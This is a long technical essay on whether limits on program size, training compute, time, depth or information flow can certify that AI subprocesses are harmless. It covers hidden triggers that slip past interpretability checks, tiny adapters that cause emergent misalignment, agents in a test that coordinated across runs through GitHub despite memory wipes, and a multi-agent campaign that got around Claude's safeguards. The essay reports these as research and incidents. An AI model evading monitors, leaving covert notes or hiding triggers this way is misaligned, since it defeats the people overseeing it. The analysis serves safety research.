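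The local learning coefficient measures how precisely training had to set the weights. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of models in which many different settings do the same thing. Let the training error rise by up to ε above its value at the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings that stay within this allowance. For small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor,

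V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the allowance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it costs λ bits of selection. If d weights all matter independently, λ is d/2, and weights that can vary freely lower it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, showed how to estimate λ by sampling settings near the trained ones. Later researchers measured single attention heads by holding the rest of the network fixed.

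These measures can disagree widely. If the inputs to the 1,000 × 1,000 table vary in every direction, every weight matters and λ is 500,000, although the rank is 10. If the inputs vary in only 10 directions, λ is 5,000. The coefficient can also miss hidden triggers, which matters for safety. A trigger that never fires on the training data doesn't affect the training error, so the weights that implement it may add nothing to λ.

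### Description length in parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition is meant to find a network's subroutines and measure them at the same time. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that the best description of something is the shortest accurate one. A list of what every neuron does would be accurate but longer than necessary. The paper's method treats all the weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and splits it into components P_1, P_2, …, P_C, each as long as θ. One component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if that fact involves neurons in several layers.

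Training adjusts the components to meet three requirements. They have to add up to the original weights. On any given input, a few of them have to reproduce the network's output without the others. And the components in use have to be simple, which the method scores by adding up their ranks in every layer l:

cost(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_{c,l})

Here s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on input x and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rank-10 table above stores ten unrelated facts, and each input needs only one of them. Splitting the table into ten rank-1 components reduces the total rank active on each input from 10 to 1. Each component takes about 2,000 numbers, or 32,000 bits at 16 bits per number, which could be compared with a size limit.

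Finding the active components exactly would require running the network with every possible combination of components deleted, so the method instead estimates each component's influence from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change. It runs the network with only the most influential components and adjusts them until the output matches the original. Because rank is always a whole number, gradual training can't reduce it directly, so the method penalizes a smooth substitute.

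Braun and colleagues tested this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first passed its inputs through a middle layer with too few dimensions to give each input its own, and the method found one component for each input. The second computed more functions than it had neurons, and the method found one component for each function. The third spread such functions over several layers, and the method still recovered each one. In all three cases the recovered mechanisms were correct to within a small error, but the method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

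A successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), uses rank-1 pieces and trains a separate function to predict which pieces matter on each input, according to the comparison in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the latest version to a language model instead of toy networks.

Requiring the components to add up to the original weights is useful for safety, because the components must then include the weights of any hidden trigger. But those weights may end up in a component that no training input activates. The formula above counts only active components, so an inspector who relied on it would miss the trigger. The components also add up to the original weights only approximately, so a trigger that needs very few weights could be lost in the error.

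### Shared parts and rival circuits

Networks often use the same neurons for several functions, which makes it unclear how much of a network's size to assign to each one. If 50 neurons compute 100 functions, the average is half a neuron per function. Counting every neuron that a function uses might instead give 20. The second count is safer to compare with a limit, but adding it up over all the functions would give 2,000 neurons in a network that has 50.

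Several circuits can also explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough to check every possible circuit, and dozens of circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Many of these had more than one valid interpretation. The team also started from algorithms and searched for the parts of the network that carried them out, and found that different algorithms fitted the same network.

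This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a network really works, but less so for a size limit. As with compressed programs, one exact equivalent under the limit is enough, however many other circuits would fit.

Finding a small circuit is difficult in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the task for networks made of plain layers of neurons. Even deciding whether some circuit of at most k neurons reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-hard. Many versions remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest tasks are easy, such as finding a circuit and one neuron it can't work without, but that circuit may be far from the smallest.

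These results assume that P ≠ NP, which Computational Complexity still described as open on December 3, 2026. The algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis that October doesn't obviously make circuit discovery easier. It solves logical formulas faster, but according to Computational Complexity it gives nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating them into formulas adds too many variables. The same may well be true of circuit discovery. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and trained networks may be easier to analyze.

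### The Minimum Circuit Size Problem

Even when engineers know exactly what a subroutine computes, the network may implement it wastefully, so they might want to know the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Unlike description length, this size is computable, because one can try all circuits in order of size. The yes-or-no version is called the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP). The input is a number s and a function's truth table, which lists the function's output for every input, and the task is to decide whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the function.

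MCSP is in NP, because a proposed circuit can be checked against the table row by row, but it is probably not easy to solve. Allender, Ilango and Vafa (2021), in *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size*, explain that a fast method for solving it would rule out secure one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which cryptography depends on. Even a fast method for roughly estimating circuit size would break the cryptography, for the same reason that underlies the natural proofs barrier.

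As of December 2026, it appears to be still unknown whether MCSP is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. Jackman's *XOR-SE in PTIME* (2026) reported in March that nobody had proved it, and said that this had been a major open question for at least 75 years. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, many of them in theoretical computer science. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists no result on MCSP among the highlights and says that none of the solutions brings P versus NP any closer. A survey published a week later, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), describes a related problem, which asks whether a short program can print a given string within a time limit. That problem is in NP, but nobody has shown it to be NP-complete either.

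It is also difficult to prove that MCSP is hard. A proof that it is NP-complete in the usual sense would also prove that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomized method that is always right, which nearly everyone believes but nobody knows how to prove. Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* may be the best indirect evidence that MCSP is hard. It shows that MCSP is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, if the circuits can also look up values of a random function.

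Two variants are closer to what engineers would face, and both are known to be hard. One allows circuits with several outputs, as most subroutines have. The other, partial MCSP, gives a list of examples instead of a full table and asks for a small circuit that agrees with all of them. Allender's *Vaughan Jones, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization* reports a proof that partial MCSP is NP-complete. A separate hardness result covers tables that list every input but leave some answers blank. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman call this result a breakthrough in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, but it assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, so it does not establish hardness by itself. A later proof reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption.

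Even a fast method for MCSP would be of little practical use, because the truth table doubles in length with each input bit. The table has about a million entries for a subroutine with 20 input bits, and more than anyone could write down for one with 300. Starting from the subroutine's own circuit avoids the table, but the problem is still hard. A circuit can shrink to a constant "no" only if no input makes it answer "yes", and checking that is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.

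This also depends on what "size" means. Allender notes that a circuit's size could be its number of gates, its number of wires or the length of its written description, and that nobody knows how to convert a method for one into a method for another.

### What an extracted circuit proves

A certificate needs only an upper bound on size, and any explicit extraction gives one, just as compressing a file does. If engineers extract a planner with 31,000 parameters of 16 bits each, its description takes about half a million bits, plus those needed to record how the parts connect. The hardness of MCSP, like padding, can make a size test reject a safe subroutine, but it can never make the test pass one that is too large.

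But the upper bound applies only to the extracted circuit, and the part of the network it came from may do more. A secret trigger that checks 40 input bits fires on about one random input in a trillion, so an extraction based on a million inputs would almost certainly miss it. Ordinary deletion tests can also miss relevant components. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that did little until someone disabled the main heads, and then took over their job.

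A certificate therefore also needs proof that the extraction left nothing out. One way is to prove that the circuit and the original agree on every input. This is infeasible in general, for the reason given above, but may be practical for a small component with few inputs.

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee, through the same counting argument that applied to short programs and random tests, which Goldberg and colleagues present as a standard theorem about learning. Suppose a search picks a half-million-bit circuit because it agrees with the original on random inputs. Showing that the two disagree on at most one input in a thousand, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, takes about 350 million inputs. If engineers choose the circuit before testing it on fresh inputs, about 14,000 are enough, because the number of other candidates no longer matters. But ruling out a trigger that fires once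 in a trillion inputs would still take about 14 trillion.

The most dependable solution is to run the extracted circuit and discard the original, so that anything the extraction missed never runs and cannot do harm. This works only for a subroutine that can run by itself, and the circuit may perform worse than the original. Researchers also often set the deleted parts to their average activity instead of removing them. Those averages are then part of the program and must be counted in its size.

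### Parameter counts and training compute

Regulators use much cruder measures, such as training compute, which apply to a whole model and don't require anyone to look inside it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations.

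The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The model's provider has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above that have to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

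Both thresholds determine who has to do extra work. Compute is useful for this because a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Neither law treats a model below the threshold as proven safe.

Neither training compute nor parameter count would be a good way to certify that a subroutine is small. Training compute doesn't measure the size of what training finds, because even a tiny network can be trained with 10^26 operations. A parameter count does give an upper bound on the size of every subroutine in a model, including hidden ones, but the bound is too loose to be useful. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it is over three million times the size of the extracted planner.

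### How quickly a fixed number goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute and fewer parameters. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, found that the number of parameters openly available models needed to match a given performance halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, a capability that takes 100 billion parameters today would take about 9 billion after a year and less than 1 billion after two.

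The second estimate may be too high because it relies on benchmarks, and developers can train small models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at everything else. Small models also often learn from the outputs of large ones, so a count of a small model's training compute may leave out much of the effort, which went into the large model.

Suppose regulators set a limit at a hundredth of the size that some dangerous capability currently requires. If the required size halves every h months, the safety margin lasts for

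h × log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6h

months. That is about four and a half years if h is 8, and just under two years if h is 3.5. Both laws allow for this to some extent. The Commission can change the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year.

The threshold n₀, the length of the shortest harmful program, doesn't change over time if the machine, the environment and the time limit stay the same. The size of the smallest harmful program anyone has found can still fall, just as the smallest known machine whose behavior can't be determined in ZFC shrank from 7,910 states to 215 without any change in the mathematics. A proven lower bound on n₀ would therefore stay valid under those conditions, while a limit based on the smallest dangerous model built so far would hold only until somebody built a smaller one.

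## How much can a small program borrow from its surroundings?

The length of the shortest harmful program, n₀, depends on the program's surroundings, which usually contain far more information than the subprocess itself. A short script can call a code library, read external data, or query a large language model. A subprocess inside a trained network can use whatever the rest of the network has computed.

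Conditional description length, C(x|y), accounts for what a program can borrow from its surroundings. It is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Suppose y is a library of a million routines. About 20 bits can identify any one of them, so each routine has a conditional description length of about 20 bits plus the length of a call instruction, even if the routine is megabytes long. If one of the routines erases a disk, a subprocess of a few bytes can erase the disk by calling it.

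### Adding up everything the program can read

There is still a limit on what a short program can produce with help. Suppose a subprocess p reads y and outputs x. We can write a program that rebuilds y from its shortest description and then runs p on it. This program needs nothing from outside, so

C(x) ≤ |p| + C(y) + c

where c covers the code that joins the two parts and marks where one ends. The complexity of the output therefore can't be much more than the length of the subprocess plus the complexity of everything it can read.

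For a 1,000-bit subprocess inside a language model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, the right-hand side could be as high as 1.6 trillion bits. The subprocess would account for less than a billionth of that, so limiting its length would barely change the total.

The same reasoning shows how y affects n₀. Suppose a program q does harm when it can read y. Joining q to a description of y gives a program that does the same harm on its own, and this program must have at least n₀ bits. Therefore

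|q| ≥ n₀ − C(y) − c

If n₀ were a million bits and the subprocess could read a 200,000-bit library, every program up to nearly 800,000 bits would still be safe. If it could read the language model instead, that limit would probably be far below zero, and the guarantee would disappear. The time limit behind n₀ also has to leave enough time to rebuild y. The shortest description of y might take far too long to unpack, so engineers would probably use the length of an ordinary compressed copy.

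These are worst cases. A terabyte of coin flips has an enormous description length but little use. A trained network's weights are much more useful, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) showed in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and prove the same inequality for tasks. They then looked for short programs that do well when they can use a model's weights without counting them toward the program's length.

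One of the tasks was GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. After pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, the three tested models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A bare script that loads and runs a model takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement took only about 1,400 more bits.

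The weights supplied nearly all of the ability. When the smaller Olmo3-7B had random weights, no program the team tried scored above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pre-training. Further training shortened the program required. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any improvement. Part of this drop may be because the post-training data included practice problems for this test. Even so, a developer who updates a model may make much shorter programs dangerous without changing the programs themselves.

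These lengths are only upper bounds, and a safety limit needs a lower bound. They also exclude the Python libraries the programs call. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could abuse this exclusion by moving a whole program into a library.

### A worm of 376 bytes

Slammer was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It was 376 bytes long and began spreading on January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. The team's technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), adds that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds.

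Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals. The worm's copies caused these failures by sending so much traffic that they overloaded networks and crashed equipment, although the worm contained no instructions to damage anything. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect.

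Slammer shows that a size limit meant to prevent every kind of harm would have had to be below 376 bytes in 2003. It doesn't show that harmful agency fits into 376 bytes, because Slammer was not an agent under the working definition. It sent copies of itself to random addresses in every situation.

The surroundings supplied the flaw, the 75,000 computers and the network that connected them. Microsoft had already released a patch, and the same 376-byte program could not infect a patched machine. The length of the shortest harmful program therefore depended on which updates people had installed.

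### An agent in a hundred lines

A short program can also borrow competence from a language model. SWE-bench, a project that tests AI systems on real programming problems, reported in July 2025 that an agent called mini-SWE-agent had solved 65% of a standard set of 500 problems. The agent consists of about 100 lines of Python, or roughly 4 kilobytes. It sends a language model a description of the problem, runs the command the model replies with, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats until the model has finished.

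More than 80 models have since taken the test with this agent, scoring from 7.8% (Command A) to 97.0% (Claude Opus 5), according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The loop is the same each time, so the difference comes from the model. Replacing the loop with a more elaborate program doesn't necessarily help. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, though with Codex it spent only about a quarter as long on each problem.

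The best score rose from 65% in July 2025 to 97% in September 2026, but a test that measured only the loop would have given the same result on both dates. If the model behind such a loop will break into computers when asked, 4 kilobytes of code and a sentence of instructions are enough to make a harmful agent.

### Small changes to a large network

A small piece of data can change a model instead of calling one. An adapter is a set of extra numbers that engineers train and add to a network's weights without retraining the original weights. A rank-1 adapter multiplies a column of numbers by a row and adds the resulting table to one of the network's tables of weights.

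A model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer could cause it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) used the same method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has about 14 billion parameters. Half of the training examples were bad medical advice and half were ordinary conversations. The adapted model then answered 56 general questions 20 times each, and an AI judge rated 28.5% of its coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 0.45% for the original model.

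The adapter contains about 19,000 numbers and takes up 38 kilobytes, slightly more than a millionth of the model's size. It can also hold most of the correction, since another 107 steps of training on corrected answers reduced the rate to 2.4%. However, some bad behaviors need a larger adapter. When Epifano tried to train the model to cheat on tasks by exploiting how they were scored, a rank-1 adapter had little effect, and the experiment needed rank 32.

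A smaller change can have broader effects than a larger one. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on code with hidden security flaws, using adapters of different ranks. The model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code 10.4% of the time with rank 1, 7.4% with rank 8, 5.1% with rank 32 and 1.3% with rank 64. When they trained all the weights instead, the rate was about 0.3%.

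Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little room to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so it strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already contains and that helps with the task. They found a pattern of activity associated with this persona and added it to another model that shared only pre-training with the first. About 2.8% of the second model's answers were then misaligned, compared with 1.1% when they added random patterns.

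If this explanation is right, a strict limit on the size of a change may push training towards reusing broad tendencies already in the network. But the evidence is limited, because the comparison of ranks used only one training run per rank and the pattern didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Training all the weights on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, at a rate of about 22%.

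The rates also depend on incidental details. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter and found that the model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when they matched the lengths. All these experiments also measure how models answer questions, not whether they pursue harmful results.

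Useful abilities can require even fewer numbers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that derives a fixed set of possible changes from the model's own weights and some random tables, then trains only how strongly to apply each one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by adjusting 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%.

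They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of maths questions, including GSM8K:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

The untrained model's GSM8K score is higher here because another team measured it. Some of the 15-point gain in the earlier experiment may therefore reflect how the test was set up. The averages are more convincing, since training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the improvement from training the whole model.

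Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. In line with this, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores. Llama models benefited much less than Qwen models, whose pre-training data may have included similar problems, and all the tests were in maths. Still, 26 bytes is only 3 more than the table of the smallest standard universal machine, and in both cases nearly everything that produces the behaviour lies outside those few bytes.

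### When small parts combine

Parts that each pass a size limit can form a system that exceeds it. The 15-state universal machine has a table with 30 entries. Suppose a separate component handles each entry and stores only what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Each component needs 6 bits, so each would pass almost any limit. When connected to each other and to a tape, the 30 components can run any program.

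Engineers can prevent this by limiting the total size. Suppose the parts are p₁, p₂, …, p_m and the plan for connecting them is w. The whole is then equivalent to a program of at most

|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |p_m| + |w| + c

bits, and a certificate covers it if this is below n₀. A thousand parts of 1,000 bits each add up to a million bits, plus the plan. Identical copies add very little, because the program can store one copy and the number it needs. They do take time to run, though, so the time limit has to cover all of their steps together.

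Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, warn that a team of AI agents can act in misaligned ways even if every member has had alignment training. Developers still have a reason to use such teams, because the teams can accomplish more than single agents at tasks such as brainstorming and coding.

The warning concerns language models and may not apply to very small subprocesses. But if it is right, testing each member of a group separately is not enough to predict what the group will do. People can also exploit this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 used a system of several agents to get around Claude's safeguards in an espionage campaign.

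### What isolation has to exclude

A size limit becomes useful again if the subprocess is isolated so that it can read only its own code and a short input. Suppose a 10,000-bit program receives a 50,000-bit input. Building that input into the code gives a program of about 60,000 bits that reads nothing else. If every program of that length is harmless when run by itself, no 50,000-bit input can make the original program do harm.

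This requires strict isolation. The subprocess must have no access to the internet, other models, or any library or part of the operating system that engineers haven't counted in y. It also must not keep data from earlier runs. If a subprocess reads 1,000 bits on each of a million runs and keeps them, it can eventually use a billion bits, but if engineers wipe its memory between runs, it can use only 1,000 at a time.

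Wiping a program's memory does not stop it from retaining information if it can leave notes somewhere else. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports an example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

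A subprocess inside a neural network is especially hard to isolate because its input comes from the rest of the network. If each token arrives as a list of 5,000 16-bit numbers, a passage of 1,000 tokens delivers 80 million bits. The rest of the network could compute a harmful plan and encode it in those numbers, and the subprocess would only have to pass it on. The harm would then happen even if the subprocess had been correctly certified as harmless by itself.

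Isolation also has to cover whatever acts on the output. A subprocess that reads nothing can still write a message, and if a language model reads it and follows the instructions in it, the subprocess has in effect called the model. Limiting the output to a few bits makes this harder.

Some jobs, such as sorting a list or solving a Sokoban level, need little from outside, and strict isolation suits them. A subprocess that answers customers' letters or repairs software needs knowledge that won't fit into a few kilobytes. The 100-line agent, for example, can do nothing without its model. For jobs like these, engineers have to count the model as part of the program, and its weights alone can take more than a trillion bits.

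## Do limits on time, depth or information flow give better guarantees?

A limit on a program's length achieves little if the program can use a trillion-bit model. Engineers can instead stop a subprocess after a fixed number of steps, limit the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, let it choose only among actions that a trusted source proposes, or allow it only a few bits of output. The last two limits hold whatever the subprocess contains or reads, so they could apply even to one that contains a large language model.

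### Checking every input

Suppose engineers stop a subprocess after T steps and erase its memory after each call. If its input has n bits, its entire behaviour consists of 2^n runs of at most T steps each. Rice's theorem no longer applies with a time limit, so engineers can run the subprocess on every input in a sealed simulation and check the outputs. They can certify the subprocess if every output is acceptable.

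This check involves only one program, which can be any length. The time required depends on the length of the input. The table shows how long the check would take on a million processors that each complete a million runs per second.

| Input length | Time to check every input |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 second |
| 50 bits | 19 minutes |
| 64 bits | 7 months |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 40 billion years |

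Eight letters of text take 64 bits. A 10 × 10 Sokoban board takes about 280 bits if each square can be in one of seven states, so nobody could check the Sokoban network this way, even though it is tiny by modern standards. The method suits a routine that reads a few sensors and picks a setting, but not one that reads emails or photographs.

The guarantee holds only if the subprocess's memory is erased between calls. If it keeps s bits, its output depends on those bits as well as its n-bit input, and the check takes 2^(n+s) runs. A subprocess with a 40-bit input takes about a second to check if it has no memory, but seven months if it can keep 24 bits. The subprocess also can't use outside tools, because their replies are further input.

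### Why there is probably no general shortcut

Many subprocesses can be shown to be harmless without trying every input, but probably not all harmless ones can. Any program that runs for at most T steps can be rewritten as a Boolean circuit, with one copy of the machine's memory for each step and gates that compute each copy from the one before. Checking the program then means deciding whether the circuit ever produces a harmful output.

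Any logical formula, such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)", is also a circuit. If the circuit's output controls a dam's floodgates, and a 1 opens them, then some input opens the gates exactly when the formula has a solution. A test that could always tell quickly whether a circuit is harmful could therefore tell quickly whether any formula has a solution, and P would equal NP. So deciding that a circuit is harmful is NP-hard, and deciding that it is harmless is coNP-hard, which means at least as hard as deciding that a formula has no solution.

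The same argument covers harmful agency. Let g be a circuit that acts as a harmful agent, let h be a harmless circuit, and let φ be a formula. Build a circuit that reads two inputs, x and y, and outputs

g(y) if φ(x) is true, and h(y) otherwise.

This circuit acts as a harmful agent on some input x exactly when φ has a solution. The hidden trigger that checks 20 input bits is a simple case where φ has exactly one solution.

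An input on which a circuit does harm is a short proof that the circuit is harmful. Nobody knows an equally short kind of proof that works for every harmless circuit, and most theorists doubt that one exists. If they are right, engineers who demand a short proof of safety will have to reject some safe circuits.

All this concerns the worst case. Chip designers routinely check circuits with far more than 64 inputs, using programs called SAT solvers that exploit regularities in how people design circuits. Trained circuits might lack those regularities. In theory, the algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 helps in some cases. A circuit with n inputs and s gates becomes a 3-SAT formula with about n + s variables, so for large enough n the algorithm should be faster than trying every input if s isn't much larger than n. When a circuit has thousands of gates for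 each input bit, trying every input may still be faster.

### One pass through a transformer

A time limit in seconds still allows a lot of computation. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so it can perform about a trillion in a millisecond, most of them in parallel. A deadline mainly restricts serial depth, the longest chain of dependent steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, with one processor per gate, the time a circuit takes is proportional to its depth.

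The serial depth a transformer uses for each token hardly depends on the question. A transformer with 100 layers uses all 100, whether the question is easy or hard. Theorists use a class of problems called TC0 to describe what a transformer can compute within this limit.

TC0 circuits use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if at least a certain number of them are 1. According to *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), a problem is in TC0 if such circuits can solve it with a depth that doesn't depend on the input's length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length.

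Circuits of threshold gates can need far fewer layers than circuits of two-input gates. Deciding whether an odd number of 1,000 bits are 1 takes at least ten layers of two-input gates, because each layer can at most double the number of input bits that a gate depends on. Three layers of threshold gates are enough. The first has 1,000 gates, and gate k checks whether at least k of the bits are 1. The second checks, for each odd k, whether gate k is on and gate k + 1 is off, which means that exactly k bits are 1. The third checks whether any gate in the second layer is on. A million bits would need more gates, but still only three layers.

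*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a single pass of a transformer is in TC0 if the number of bits in its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The proof builds a circuit for each part of the transformer:

1. The numbers at one position in an n-token text have about c log₂ n bits in total, for some constant c. Anything the network computes from them alone fits in a lookup table with about n^c rows. A circuit of depth 3 can store such a table.
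2. Attention also has to add up numbers from all n positions. Threshold circuits can do this in some constant depth, a.
3. A transformer with d layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d. The length n doesn't appear in this formula, so the depth stays the same however long the text is.

An earlier paper, *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021), had proved this only for a simplified kind of attention. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the result by showing that the circuits have a very regular layout. Conversely, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if given enough pause tokens, which are blank tokens that add room for parallel work.

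### What a depth limit excludes

Most theorists believe that some fairly simple problems are outside TC0, such as tracking five cups through a long series of rearrangements. If they are right, any given transformer fails at this task in a single pass once the series is long enough. Planning a series of actions with uncertain results, a problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention, is closer to harmful agency. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of reasonable size can solve this problem in general, even if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

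These are only conjectures, and the exponential-time hypothesis was also a popular conjecture until October. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't show that a particular 100-layer network fails on a particular task.

Some tasks that look sequential also need little depth. Suppose that each of 1,000 boxes contains the number of another box, and the task is to start at box 1 and follow the numbers for 512 steps. If the number in every box is replaced at the same time with the number in the box it points to, each number then covers two steps instead of one. Each further round doubles the distance, so after nine rounds each number covers 512 steps. Attention heads are good at this kind of lookup, so a 100-layer transformer has far more layers than this task needs.

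Depth limits also exclude nothing unless size is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a lookup table can compute any function of n bits at a depth of about n, although it needs around 2^n gates. A very shallow circuit can therefore implement a harmful policy as a table.

A transformer can get around its depth limit by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore run up to a million layers in sequence. The transformers that simulate Turing machines rely on the same loop. But in a standard transformer, written tokens are the only way to get information from later layers back to earlier ones. If the model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each pass sends back at most 17 bits, in the form of a token that people can read.

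### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this observation into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a person could interpret, such as a written token. As with description length, upper bounds are much easier to find than the exact value, since any equivalent circuit of reasonable size gives one. For four models in the Gemma 3 family, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Calculating them by hand takes hours, while the team's released program takes a few seconds and gives bounds about 28% higher.

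The numbers are much larger than the number of layers because each layer contains several long sums, and adding up n numbers two at a time takes log₂ n rounds. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a similar measure in standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, S is the number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling d adds only 400. No openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

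Design changes can have much larger effects. Some experimental models feed their internal numbers straight back into the first layer instead of writing a token. After 1,000 rounds, the 8,600 in the example becomes 8.6 million. The Sokoban network has a similar loop: it uses nine layers per move but carries its internal state from one move to the next, so after 100 moves a plan may have been through 900 layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if a model can save its internal state permanently and build on it in later sessions, no limit based on the network's dimensions applies.

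The measure also depends on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma is a language model that drafts a block of text and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states are uninterpretable, but only 1.1 times if people can interpret them.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore proposed a rule that developers can apply before training. Roughly, a written token counts as interpretable if three conditions hold:

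- The network first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people can understand.
- Its developers haven't added new kinds of output with no such meaning.
- They haven't retrained the network to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

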